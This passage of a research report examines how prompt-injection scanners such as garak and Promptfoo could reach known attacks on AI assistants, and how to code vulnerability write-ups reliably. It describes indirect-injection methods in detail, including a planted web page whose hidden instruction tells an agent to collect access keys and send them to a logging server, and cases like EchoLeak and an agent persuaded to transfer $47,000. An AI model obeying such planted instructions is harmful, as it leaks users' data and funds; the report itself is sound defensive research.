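Wunder and colleagues found no relation between years of using CVSS and correct answers, but participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. The statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation between participants, so keeping the codebook open while coding is worthwhile but won't eliminate disagreement.

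The study also shows how agreement statistics can mislead. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which treats the possible values as evenly spaced points on a scale. The 70–30 split between Network and Local gave a coefficient of 0.33, which they class as poor. For a flaw that lets an attacker intercept traffic, about 60% chose Network and nearly 30% chose Adjacent, and the coefficient was 0.75. Participants hardly agreed more on this flaw, but the coefficient was higher because Adjacent is next to Network on the scale, as the researchers point out. The codebook's levels, such as *host* and *member*, have no such spacing, so two different codes should simply count as a disagreement.

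### Language models as coders

A language model could fill in hundreds of coding sheets in an afternoon. The closest test of whether it would fill them in well is in *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), which collected 4,281 public bug bounty reports and tested eight models on 240 of them. The vendor and the finder had agreed on the CVSS values for all 240. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.17%.

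Most of the errors overstated severity. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

Feng and colleagues read four reports closely and traced part of this to two patterns in the models' ratings. First, the models treated what a flaw could lead to as if it had already happened. For example, one report described a way to overwrite files, and its finder remarked that an attacker could plant a login key. The agreed label records no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable rating scored that loss as High. Second, the models tended to assume the worst case when information was missing.

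These habits would cause opposite errors in a requirement profile. A model that mistakes a possible effect for the claimed one will add requirements, such as a remote control server for the GitHub Copilot attack. One that assumes the worst case will omit requirements, because the worst attacker needs no account or special settings. The errors would fall in different fields, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

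Most of the eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are old. Feng and colleagues also tried two newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but on only four reports. Opus 5.5, which had calculation tools, got the arithmetic right every time, but it inferred an account takeover from a report that claimed only that a user could change an email address without a password. The prompt allowed "undetermined" as an answer and, encouragingly, both models gave it for attack vector and privileges on all three reports about software libraries. A model used as a coder should therefore have "not reported" as an explicit option.

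The human labels weren't much more consistent. The bug bounty platform Huntr and the US National Vulnerability Database had each published scores for those four reports, and they disagreed on three. The email flaw got 8.1 from one and 3.5 from the other. So some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

Researchers can check a model's codes by hand, as Mecca and colleagues did for SkillSecurer. They ran rival scanners on skills containing planted attacks and used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether each scanner's findings concerned the planted attack or something else. They then reviewed 64 of these cases themselves and confirmed the model's classification in 52, or 81.3%. Ten of the 12 disagreements involved one scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, whose broad explanations were hard to match to a particular piece of evidence. The overall figure doesn't show this concentration, so an audit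 of machine coding should give results for each field and each kind of product. The 81.3% is also raw agreement, with no correction for chance, and it is not an estimate for all the model's decisions because the sample deliberately included uncertain cases.

SkillSecurer must also quote the passage behind each finding, and the software discards the finding if the passage isn't in the skill. The "supporting passage" column of the coding sheet could work the same way. Having a second model repeat the coding would be weaker protection. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which different models made correlated errors on the same vague descriptions.

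### Thirty-six incidents and two totals

Some disagreements arise after the coding is finished. In one passage, Brodt and colleagues count persistence in five of the twelve incidents from 2024, and in another they count it in six. Their table of incidents supports five. The text also credits two of the 2024 attacks with five stages, while both the summary table and a recount of the incidents give three. The number of attacks with four or more stages is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract, "at least fifteen" in the introduction and 22 in the summary table. ("At least" makes these technically compatible.)

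These discrepancies don't overturn the paper's argument that attacks have become more elaborate, but a reader can't tell whether somebody added wrongly or changed a code late and forgot to update a sentence. The paper defines each stage in prose and describes the scheme as a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy. It doesn't report a codebook, the number of coders or an agreement figure.

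Seven of the eight attacks coded above also appear in that paper's table, so the table can serve as a rough stand-in for a second coder. For five of the seven, its entry for how the attack gets in fits the attacker position recorded here. For GitHub Copilot, Brodt and colleagues list code, an issue or a web page, while the codebook records only the source file that Rehberger demonstrated. For DeepSeek, they list a direct prompt, while the code above is *outsider* because the unit being coded is the uploaded file. Rehberger did both, so the two codings disagree because they describe different attack paths, and neither is a mistake.

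### A procedure for coding

Wunder and colleagues' coding of their own survey comments is a good model. One researcher drafted the codes, and two people then applied them to the same 40 of the 311 comments, five for each flaw. They discussed their differences, revised the codebook and coded all the comments. Kappa was above 0.75 for 11 of the 21 codes and above 0.4 for seven more. The remaining three codes were catch-alls for unclear statements.

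For requirement profiles, the pilot could use about twenty write-ups spread across workplace assistants, coding tools and consumer products. At least one of the two coders should have had no part in writing the codebook, since its author knows what the rules were supposed to mean. After the codebook revision, the coders discard the pilot codes and start again.

In the main round, both coders first divide the write-ups into units separately and compare their lists, which would have caught the DeepSeek difference. After they settle the units, each coder codes all of them alone with the codebook open. They calculate agreement before discussing anything, and treat "not reported" as a code like any other. For each question, they publish the full table of codes beside the raw agreement and kappa, because a reader who sees only the 84% agreement or only the kappa of 0.24 will be misled. Separating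 stated codes from inferred ones would also help. If the inferred codes account for most of the disagreement, the remedy is a stricter rule about when to infer.

A third person then reviews the disagreements using both coders' sheets and the supporting passages. If a rule was ambiguous, that person rewrites it, and the coders recode every unit it affects. If the write-up doesn't settle the matter, the final code is "not reported", even when two of the three people lean the same way, because a guess would hide uncertainty that the coverage estimate should reflect.

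The published file should contain both coders' original codes, the final code and the reason for it. A script can then calculate every total in the text from that file, which keeps the totals consistent. Publishing the disagreements also lets finders correct specific entries, for example by emailing the licence they used if it is missing.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the codes are right, because two coders can draw the same wrong inference from the same vague sentence. Reproducing a random subsample of the flaws would check the codes directly. A tester gathers exactly what the profile lists, tries the attack, and then removes one item at a time to check that the profile is minimal. At the pace of Mu's analysts, twenty flaws would take about 200 hours. If all twenty profiles were correct, the error rate among the flaws they were drawn from would be below about 14% with 95% confidence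 (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

That sample can include only flaws that somebody can still reproduce, mostly those in software whose old versions can still be installed. When the vendor of a hosted assistant has already fixed the flaw, the best substitute is probably to send the completed sheet to the person who found it and ask which items they could have done without.

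## Which coded flaws can a scanner reach?

An endpoint scanner using an API from one new account could not have reached any of the eight coded attacks, even with a hostile web page and a callback server. A test tenant with several accounts and real client programs could have reached seven. These results come from comparing what each attack needs with what each kind of scan has. Nobody ran the scans, and nobody could now, because the vendors have fixed all eight flaws.

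### The matching rule

A capability profile uses the same six fields as a requirement profile, but describes what one configured run of a scanner provides. The proposed rule is that the run reaches a flaw if it meets every requirement. Where a field is a set, such as client software, the run must have everything the flaw needs. Where the levels have an order, such as one request and one conversation, the run must offer at least the level that the flaw needs. If Rᵢ(f) is what flaw *f* requires in field *i*, and Cᵢ(s) is what run *s* provides, then

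reach(s, f) = 1 if Cᵢ(s) meets Rᵢ(f) in all six fields, and 0 otherwise.

A scanner therefore can't reach a flaw unless it meets the requirement in every field. A scan of Marlow that saves the replies only as text can't reach the flaw, even if it has everything else it needs.

When a flaw has alternative routes, the run has to meet all the requirements of at least one of them. When a write-up leaves a requirement unclear, the result is "undetermined" only if the run meets all the others, since any unmet requirement would already block the run.

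### What the tools can do, and what they do by default

The scanner garak has the most fully documented defaults. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* dates version 0.15.0 to May 2026 and lists 0.16.0 in August and 0.17.0 in September, so the newest release may do more than the profile below describes. The general connector in garak sends each prompt to one web address with one access key and reads text from the reply. It waits 20 seconds by default, which may be too short for an agent that visits a series of pages.

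Each garak probe has an "active" setting that determines whether a default run includes it, although the project's introduction describes a default run as trying every probe. Two newer probes that might seem relevant here are inactive.

One of them, GOAT, uses an attacking model that reads the target's last answer, picks a strategy and writes the next message, for up to five turns. By default, garak draws five goals for GOAT from a public collection of harmful requests, so the probe tries to get forbidden text out of the target. It tries to steal data only if the tester writes a goal for that.

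The other probe, Agent Breaker, attacks an agent's tools. The tester lists the tools, or the probe asks the agent which ones it has. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool, writes an exploit and checks the result, with up to five attempts per tool. Although garak labels this a multi-turn probe, every turn starts a new conversation, so under the codebook it is a series of single requests. The probe also sends only typed prompts, so it can ask an agent to misuse its mail tool but can't send the agent an email.

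Promptfoo has a wider gap between its default run and what a tester can build with it. Its *Red team Configuration* lists defaults of five tests per plugin (a generator of one type of attack) and three delivery strategies, which are the plain test and two jailbreaking methods. A tester can also repeat the tests as an ordinary user and as an administrator, each with a saved session, or replace the connection with a script. One example script opens a browser, types the prompt into a web page and returns the results as text. The documentation has no version number, so the profile below is dated October 2026.

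Less detail is available for the other two tools. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's PyRIT runs single-turn and multi-turn attacks and has a component for cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The paper doesn't give PyRIT's version or state whether it includes a callback server. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a new feature of Giskard Hub 3.1.0 in which attacking agents explore the target, build a risk model and run targeted attacks. The notes date this version 2026-11-03, which is either a future date or 11 March with the day and month reversed.

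The profiles in this table are judgements under the proposed rules. "Default" in the tenant column means the tool adds nothing to the test account it is given.

| Run | Attacker position | Accounts | Tenant configuration | Client software | Callback server | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.15.0, default | User | One | Default | None | None | One request |
| garak with GOAT | User | One | Default | None | None | One conversation |
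| Promptfoo, October 2026, default | User | One | Default | None | None | One request |
| Promptfoo with planted pages | User, host | One | Default | None | Logging | One conversation |
| Promptfoo with a custom script | User, plus any the script adds | Several, through saved sessions | Whatever the tester prepares | Rendering page, if the script opens a browser | Whatever the tester adds | Whatever the script allows |
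| PyRIT, version not reported | User, plus some planted content | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | One conversation |
| Giskard Hub 3.1.0 | User | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### How Promptfoo plants a web page

Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* explains how a scan can test for indirect injection without the tester running a website. When the goal is to steal data, the test works like this:

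1. The tester's copy of Promptfoo asks Promptfoo's server for a web page.
2. The server writes a page that suits the target's purpose, such as a software company's blog, and hides an instruction in it. It chooses at random between invisible text, an HTML comment and a passage worked into the prose.
3. Promptfoo sends the target a harmless-looking request to visit the page and summarise it.
4. The target fetches the page with its own browsing tool and reads the instruction, which might be to collect access keys and add them to a certain web address.
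5. That address belongs to Promptfoo's server, which logs any request that arrives, including the data in it.
6. If a request arrives, the target fails the test.

In a multi-turn attack, the server rewrites the page after each turn and moves the hidden instruction.

The service gives the tester the *host* position and a *logging* server, which an ordinary endpoint scan lacks. The target must be able to fetch web pages, and the tester must use Promptfoo's cloud service, which creates the pages and tracks the requests. Marlow reads only mail, so this test wouldn't work on it.

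The log is better evidence than a judge's reading of the reply, but it records only requests that reach the server. Promptfoo's *Data Exfiltration Plugin* includes an attack that puts the stolen data in an image's address. A chat page would load the image and leak the data, but a programming interface may just return the address as text, so the server receives no request and the target passes. A target can also fail wrongly, because any request counts as a failure even if it contains no secret.

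If the tracking identifiers are missing or malformed, a model judges the reply instead. Promptfoo warns that unavailable tracking is not evidence that an agent is secure, so readers need to know whether each pass came from tracking or from a model's judgment.

### Agents that can visit only approved sites

Many companies limit their agents to a list of approved websites. Such an agent can't open Promptfoo's planted page. Chen and colleagues argue that adding a hostile site to the list would invalidate the test, because it changes the policy the company wants to test.

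IPI-proxy alters approved pages on their way to the agent and leaves the list of approved pages unchanged. The tester routes the agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. When the agent requests an approved page, the proxy fetches it from the real site, inserts a hidden instruction in the copy, and passes that copy to the agent. A separate tracker records any resulting callback.

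The proxy has 820 attack strings from six published collections, three ways to disguise them and six places on the page to insert them. That makes 820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760 possible versions of a single page, although a tester would normally set a limit for each session.

The approach assumes that an attacker could have put the text on the approved site. Chen and colleagues reasonably point to comment fields, wiki edits and third-party widgets. But the insertion points also include the page's header and scripts, where commenters normally can't write. A successful attack there shows what the site's owner could do (*host*). A stranger may also be able to carry out an attack that works in the body of the page (*outsider*), provided the site accepts that kind of text.

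The tester also has to control the agent's network connection. A company can do that for an agent it runs itself, but a customer can't do it for a hosted assistant that fetches pages from the vendor's servers. If the agent can contact only approved addresses, the tracker must be at one of them, which is the *permitted domain* requirement again. The paper presents the tool's design, so it is still unknown how often these pages would fool real agents.

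Chen and colleagues also claim that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo deliver attacks only to the model's interface and not through the content it retrieves. Promptfoo's documentation contradicts this. IPI-proxy does add the ability to alter a page that the agent already has permission to read.

### Eight attacks against four profiles

The first three of these profiles are simplified versions of the runs above. The fourth is what a well-equipped security team might build.

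| Profile | Attacker position | Accounts | Tenant configuration | Client software | Callback server | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text request | User | One ordinary | Default | None | None | One request |
| Multi-turn session | User | One ordinary | Default | None | None | One conversation |
| Planted content with callback | User, host | One ordinary | Default | None | Logging | One conversation |
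| Instrumented test tenant | User, member, outsider, host | Several, inside and outside the tenant | Any feature, connector or seeded data | Rendering page, logged-in browser, desktop or coding tool | Logging, active replies | Later session, outside event |

The next table applies the matching rule to the codes assigned earlier. It shows whether each kind of run could have reached the flaw while the flaw was live, and lists any fields that would have prevented this.

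| Case | Single text request | Multi-turn session | Planted content with callback | Instrumented test tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | No: position, accounts, tenant, client, callback | No: same fields | No: position, accounts, tenant, client | Yes |
| EchoLeak | No: position, accounts, tenant, client, callback | No: same fields | No: position, accounts, tenant, client | Yes |
| ForcedLeak | No: position, tenant, client, callback | No: same fields | No: position, tenant, client, callback | No: callback (permitted domain) |
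| GitHub Copilot | No: position, client | No: same fields | No: client | Yes |
| SpAIware | No: position, client, callback, time | No: same fields | No: client, time | Yes |
| Reprompt | No: position, tenant, client, callback | No: same fields | No: position, tenant, client, callback | Yes |
| Claude `web_fetch` | No: position, tenant, callback | No: same fields | No: tenant, callback | Yes |
| DeepSeek, uploaded file | No: position, client, callback | No: same fields | No: position, client | Yes |
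| *DeepSeek, typed prompt only* | No: client | No: client | No: client | Yes |

Being able to hold a conversation doesn't let a scanner reach any more of the eight flaws. Seven need only one request, and SpAIware needs a second, separate conversation, so extending the first doesn't help. More turns might make a model that initially refuses more likely to comply, but that doesn't change which flaws the scanner can reach.

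In six cases, planting content removes at least one obstacle to scanning, but at least one other remains. The GitHub Copilot flaw comes closest to being reachable, because the scanner lacks only the client. Promptfoo has tests for coding agents, including one that hides instructions in a project's files. But the Copilot flaw depended on VS Code's settings file, so a tester would have needed a script to operate the editor.

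The attack on Claude is also fairly close to being within a scanner's reach. A tester could meet the *seeded data* requirement by using the account for a few days to give Claude something to remember. The server would be harder to supply. Promptfoo rewrites its planted page between turns, but the attack required a new set of links after every page Claude visited within a single turn, so a tester would have to write a server that provides them.

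ForcedLeak is the only attack the test tenant can't reach, because the tenant doesn't come with a domain on Salesforce's approved list. Adding the tester's own domain to the list would raise the same objection that Chen and colleagues make about approved sites. While the flaw was live, though, a tester could have checked the list for expired domains and bought the one that Noma Security's researchers used.

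Many of the codes are inferences, but changing one would rarely change a result. Every "no" under the first two profiles has at least two unmet fields, except for the typed prompt, which isn't one of the eight units. Under planted content, only the GitHub Copilot result depends on a single field, and Rehberger's write-up explicitly states that he used VS Code. Still, the eight attacks are not a representative sample.

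### Why a test tenant is no longer endpoint scanning

To point an endpoint scanner at another product, the tester changes the address, the key and the template. To set up the test tenant, somebody has to buy licences, choose settings, create accounts for a victim and a colleague, fill the victim's mailbox and install the clients. Almost none of that work can be reused for the next product.

A scanner checks the reply, but in the test tenant, the reply to an EchoLeak attack might look like a good summary. The proof that the attack worked is in the browser's network traffic and the callback server's log. "Instrumented" means that the tester collects these records and can match them to a particular attack.

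A determined tester could automate most of this and start it from a scanner. Promptfoo sets no limit on the number of requests or actions in a custom script, so one script could send the email, wait overnight, open the victim's browser and read the server log. That run would count as reaching EchoLeak, but it would depend on the custom script and the tenant used for the test, and somebody who installs Promptfoo and accepts the defaults has neither. A capability profile therefore describes a configured run rather than a product.

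### Reaching, triggering and recognising

A run can reach a flaw if it has the necessary equipment. To find the flaw, the run must also send an input that produces the harmful effect and record that effect as a success.

The typed DeepSeek prompt, which made the chat page run part of a reply as code, shows how a scan can fail at each stage. A scanner that reads DeepSeek's replies through an API can't reach this flaw because it never loads the chat page. A Promptfoo script that opens the real page in a browser can reach the flaw, but triggers it only if a prompt gets DeepSeek to write code that the page will run. Even then, if the script returns only the text of the answer, the judge receives an ordinary list of programming examples and passes it. For the judge to catch the flaw, the script would have to report that the page had run the code.

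Whether a scanner triggers a flaw depends partly on how many times it tries each prompt. Garak's configuration page gives a default of five attempts per prompt, while the project's introduction gives ten. If a prompt works one time in ten and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten. Extra attempts may not help if the prompt is wrong.

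### How much the judge matters

Recognition is easier to study because researchers can give the same replies to different judges. Erez, Hofman and colleagues did this in *When Scanners Lie* (2026), using garak 0.13.2. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three runs per model, with up to 100 prompts per category in each run, produced about 23,000 replies.

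They then compared garak's own detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, with a general-purpose judge based on the model Grok-4.1. Both scored the same replies, so any difference came from the choice of judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading, which tests whether a model will support false claims.

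To assess which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories without access to the other verdicts. Garak's detectors matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. On a sample of 200 replies, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93%, wrongly reporting ten successes and missing four. The human was the paper's first author, so a second annotator would have made this check more convincing.

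The averages hide large differences between categories. For prompts that ask for malware, garak's detectors matched the reference labels 20.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for Grok. In four categories garak's detectors did better, including one that tests whether a model repeats its training data (88% against 79%). Replacing every detector with Grok added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only 17 of the detectors gave the best overall result, 89.9%.

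Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported attack success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate the range for each category from the share of replies on which Grok and the reference model disagree. This gives the largest possible error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a success rate. But 33 may be too low as a maximum, because Grok matched the reference only 59.5% of the time in the category on controversial topics, where the same formula would give a range of about 40 points.

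This study replaces the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues as a guide to how often judges are wrong, although it covers only one scanner, in a version that is already several releases old. The result most relevant to the coded flaws is for garak's cross-site category, which includes attempts to leak private data through links. In that category, garak's detectors matched the reference labels about 64% of the time, and none of the three model judges did better than about 74%.

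All these judges read only the prompt and the reply. The proof that the coded attacks worked is in a server's log or, for GitHub Copilot, on the victim's screen, so a judge that was better at interpreting text would still miss it.

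## How do the codes become a coverage estimate?

A coverage estimate is the share of a defined set of flaws that a defined scanner run is expected to find. The codes give only the share of flaws that the run can reach. Experiments are needed to determine whether the run's prompts would trigger those flaws and whether its judge would detect them.

### What to fix before counting

The coder starts by defining the population, for example every flaw made public between July 2025 and June 2026 in an open-source agent framework. The rules for what counts as a flaw matter as much as the dates. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may not be a unit under the proposed rules, and if it isn't, the coder leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator.

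The definition of the scanner run should include the product's name and version, its connection to the target, the tests switched on, the number of attempts per prompt and the judge.

The fairest scanner version to test is usually the last one released before the first write-up in the population. A scanner released after a flaw became public may contain a test copied from the write-up, so finding that flaw proves little about whether it would find the next one. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010), a study of web scanners, raises a similar concern about well-known test sites, which some scanners may have been optimised for. A team that only wants to know whether its current scanner covers old flaws can test the newest version, but this produces a different estimate.

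The coder should write all this down before seeing any results. Someone who chooses the population afterwards can move the figure a long way.

### Three shares

Coverage is the product of three shares:

C = R × T × G

- *R* is the share of the population that the run can reach.
- *T* is the share of the reached flaws that it triggers at least once.
- *G* is the share of the triggered flaws that it reports.

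Suppose the population is 60 flaws in agent frameworks. The run can reach 6 of them, triggers 4 of those and reports 3. Coverage is then 6/60 × 4/6 × 3/4 = 3/60, or 5%. Better prompts and a perfect judge could raise it to at most 10%. Doupé and colleagues make the same point about web scanners, which might miss a flaw if their attack engine is poor but will surely miss it if they can't reach the page.

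Each share covers only the flaws that passed the previous stage, so multiplying the shares doesn't assume that the stages are independent. The estimate becomes unreliable when someone takes a share from another study. For example, Erez and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for garak's own detectors, but that figure is an average over categories that range from 2% to 100%. Using it as *G* for a set of agent frameworks would be little better than a guess.

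### How much repeated attempts help

*T* depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For *p* = 5%, that chance is about 64% after 20 tries and passes 95% after 59.

The formula needs a separate *p* for each flaw. Suppose the scanner's prompts trigger half the reached flaws on 10% of tries and never trigger the other half. The average success rate is still 5%, but after 20 tries the run triggers only 44% of the reached flaws, because repeating the prompts doesn't help with the second half.

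Repeats may not be independent either. Erez and colleagues ran their target models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so sending the same prompt 20 times is closer to one attempt than to 20.

Some attacks need far more tries than a scan normally makes. According to a note by Brodt and colleagues, the message that persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 was attempt number 482. If every message had a 1 in 482 chance, 20 tries would succeed about 4% of the time. (The attempts presumably used different wording, so this isn't a real success rate.)

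More attempts also give the judge more chances to recognise a successful reply. If it recognises each one independently with probability *g*, the run finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − pg)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.05, *g* = 0.7 and *k* = 20, that is 51%. Multiplying the 64% chance of at least one successful reply by the 70% recognition rate gives 45%, which is too low. But a judge that looks for a fixed phrase may miss the same kind of reply every time, in which case more attempts don't help. More attempts also make false alarms more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies has a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 20.

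### A recount of 36 incidents

Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 incidents and studies gives a rough idea of how large *R* could be for a simple scanner. The counts below are new and use the table's initial access column. In five rows, the attacker's instruction arrives as direct user input:

- *GPT-4V Visual Injection* (October 2023) uses an image with hidden text to change the model's response.
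- *ArtPrompt* (February 2024) disguises a request as ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters, to obtain harmful content.
- *APwT* (August 2024) uses a typed prompt to make an application deny service or change its database tables.
- *DeepSeek* (November 2024) uses a typed prompt to run hostile code in the chat page and take over an account.
- *Freysa* (November 2024) uses a message to make the agent transfer funds.

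The five rows are 13.9% of the 36. All five are among the 15 rows from 2023 and 2024, where they make up a third, and none are among the 21 from 2025 and 2026.

Of the other 31 rows, eight begin with a web page and eight with an email, chat message, calendar invitation or shared document. Four begin with a web form, ticket or GitHub issue, and four with source code or a repository. Two use a link, two use a file that the victim supplies, and one uses a malicious tool server. The last two list either several routes or just "untrusted content".

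The count of five rows is uncertain. A user who uploads a stranger's picture to GPT-4V is the victim, so the position code would be *outsider*, as it was for the file uploaded to DeepSeek. If the picture counts anyway because the user supplies it, three later rows could count for a similar reason, which would bring the total to eight. Notion AI reads an uploaded document, Claude Cowork reads a skill file, and Reprompt's link fills in the user's question.

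Stricter rules lower the count. A text-only scanner can't send the picture. A judge that reads only the reply has no direct evidence of a changed database, code running in a browser or a money transfer, so APwT, DeepSeek and Freysa no longer count.

| Rows counted | Number | Share of 36 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input, plus files and links the user supplies | 8 | 22.2% | 12% to 38% |
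| Direct user input | 5 | 13.9% | 6% to 29% |
| Direct input, text only | 4 | 11.1% | 4% to 25% |
| Direct input, effect visible in the reply | 2 | 5.6% | 2% to 18% |
| Direct input, text only, effect visible in the reply | 1 | 2.8% | 0.5% to 14% |

ArtPrompt is the only row left at the bottom. Its effect is harmful content, which may not count as a security effect, and a coder who excludes it for that reason gets zero.

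The Wilson interval is a standard range for the proportion behind a small sample. With observed share *p̂*, sample size *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For five of 36 rows, this comes to (0.192 ± 0.125) / 1.107, or 6.1% to 28.7%. For none of the 21 recent rows, the range is 0% to 15.5%, so even these are consistent with a fair number of direct attacks.

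The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because they account only for random sampling error and these prominent incidents are not a random sample. Twelve of the 36 also come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and reflect his interests and methods.

### Why the recount is only a ceiling

The 13.9% is an upper limit on reach for a scanner that acts as an ordinary user and can send text and images, because initial access corresponds to only one of the six fields, attacker position. A run has to meet all six. The typed DeepSeek prompt, for example, also needs a *rendering page*.

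The count also leaves out *T* and *G*. Nobody ran a scanner against these 36 targets, and the table doesn't show whether a scanner's prompts would have worked, so it would be wrong to conclude that scanners find 14% of AI vulnerabilities.

The ceiling depends on the scanner's profile. A scanner that can also plant a web page gains the eight web-page rows and two more in which a page is one of several routes, which raises the ceiling to 15 of 36, or 42%. But such a ceiling can be far too high. Among the eight attacks coded in full, the planted-content profile had the right attacker position for three but covered none, because it didn't meet the requirements in other fields.

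### Unclear write-ups and wrong codes

Suppose that the run can reach six of the 60 flaws in the invented set, and that nine of the other 54 are undetermined because their write-ups omit something such as the licence. *R* is 6/60, or 10%, if the run can reach none of those nine, and 15/60, or 25%, if it can reach them all. The coder should publish both figures.

Dropping the nine unclear write-ups gives 6/51, or 11.8%, but this assumes that they describe the same mix of flaws as the clear ones. They may not, since a finder with a complicated set-up has more details they could forget to include. If the 60 write-ups are a sample from a larger set, the coder can account for both sampling and the unclear write-ups by taking the lower end of the Wilson interval for 6/60 and the upper end of the interval for 15/60, which gives a range of about 5% to 37%.

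Coding errors need a different correction. Let *q* be the share that the coder marks as reachable. Let *s* be the share of truly reachable flaws that the coder marks correctly, and *u* the same for unreachable flaws. Then q = sR + (1 − u)(1 − R), which rearranges to

R = (q + u − 1) / (s + u − 1)

With *q* = 10%, *s* = 90% and *u* = 95%, the corrected share is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Almost half of the "reachable" codes would be wrong, because unreachable flaws are so common in this set that even a 5% error rate among them produces many false entries.

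The values of *s* and *u* have to come from rechecking a large sample. Suppose somebody rechecks 40 unreachable flaws and finds two wrong codes. That gives *u* = 95%, with a Wilson interval from about 84% to 99%. If *s* is fixed at 90%, the corrected *R* could then be anything from zero to almost 10%. With a range that wide, the coder should report the uncorrected share too.

The correction should also be specific to each category of flaw. In Erez and colleagues' check against 200 human labels, the reference model had ten false successes and four misses, so its total was six too high, or three percentage points. Seven of the ten false successes came from two categories, and three of the four misses came from another. Subtracting three points from every category would correct the total but make the estimates for most categories less accurate.

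### Separate results for each kind of product

The 13.9% in the recount doesn't describe any particular kind of product. These are the same 36 rows, sorted by Brodt and colleagues' categories:

| Category | Rows | Direct user input |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and search assistants | 8 | 1 |
| Workplace assistants | 8 | 0 |
| Coding assistants | 7 | 0 |
| Computer-use agents | 4 | 0 |
| AI worms | 3 | 0 |
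| General agents | 3 | 1 |
| Multimodal systems | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptocurrency agents | 1 | 1 |

For a company buying an office assistant, the relevant figure is the zero out of eight, although its Wilson interval extends to 32%. The overall share can also change when the mix of products changes. All seven coding-assistant rows date from 2025, and they would have lowered the overall share even if nothing had changed within any category.

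The categories themselves need checking. Reprompt, for example, is in the workplace group, although it was an attack on a consumer product.

### What happened when researchers tested older tools

Studies of older security and programming tools have measured detection directly by running the tools on known flaws. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel tested three static bug detectors, which look for mistakes in source code without running it, on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that the three tools found 4.5% of the bugs, or about 27.

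Habib and Pradel also looked at why the tools missed the rest. Variants of the existing detectors could have found some of these bugs. Others were specific to one domain and matched no known bug pattern. The tools mostly found different bugs, so a team that runs two AI scanners should estimate their combined coverage directly. Adding the two figures would double-count any bug that both found.

A later estimate of what such tools could find is much higher. Greg Wilson (2023), in *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?*, reviews a study that turned problems found in manual code review into rules. The study concluded that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of all bugs. The two studies used different data, but the gap between 4.5% found and perhaps 75% findable is a good reason not to present reach as detection.

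Deciding whether a tool has found a particular bug is difficult. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* counted a success whenever SpotBugs, a popular detector for Java, gave any warning on the line that contained the bug. By this lenient rule, SpotBugs located about 12% of the bugs and produced more than 200 million warnings in total. Some of the matches must have been accidental, and the paper acknowledges that the true rate is lower. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* studied five tools and 102 reproducible null-pointer bugs from 42 projects. It used two existing methods to match warnings to bugs and introduced two more. An AI scanner that reports "possible data leak" on every second test poses the same problem, because some of its reports could match real leaks by chance.

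Doupé and colleagues' experiment is closer to AI scanning because web scanners also send inputs to a running application and analyze the responses. They built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko with 16 planted flaws and ran 11 scanners against it in three configurations. The scanner got only the site's address in the first configuration and also got a login in the second. In the third, a person first browsed to the vulnerable pages and carried out tasks such as uploading a picture.

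Eight of the 16 flaws were not found by any scanner in any configuration. By a count of the published results, the best individual scanners found six, or 37.5%. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

The failures occurred at all three stages:

- *Reach.* One flaw was behind a form made with Flash, an old format for interactive web content. No scanner found it in the first two configurations, but six did once a person had led them to it.
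- *Trigger.* Changing the user number in a web address revealed other people's profiles. Only three scanners tried a different number, and only one of those tried a number that worked.
- *Recognition.* NTOSpider logged in to the administrator's page by guessing the password "admin" but didn't report a weak password. Webinspect planted hostile code in a comment and didn't report that either.

Doupé and colleagues scored each flaw separately for how hard it was to reach and how hard it was to detect. They note that the scores are subjective, but the Flash flaw shows why separate scores are useful. It got the lowest difficulty score for detection and, without human help, one of the highest for reach.

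They also counted false alarms. Webinspect and Acunetix were among the scanners that found six flaws, so they would get the same coverage estimate. But Webinspect raised between 215 and 317 false alarms, depending on the configuration, while Acunetix never raised more than seven.

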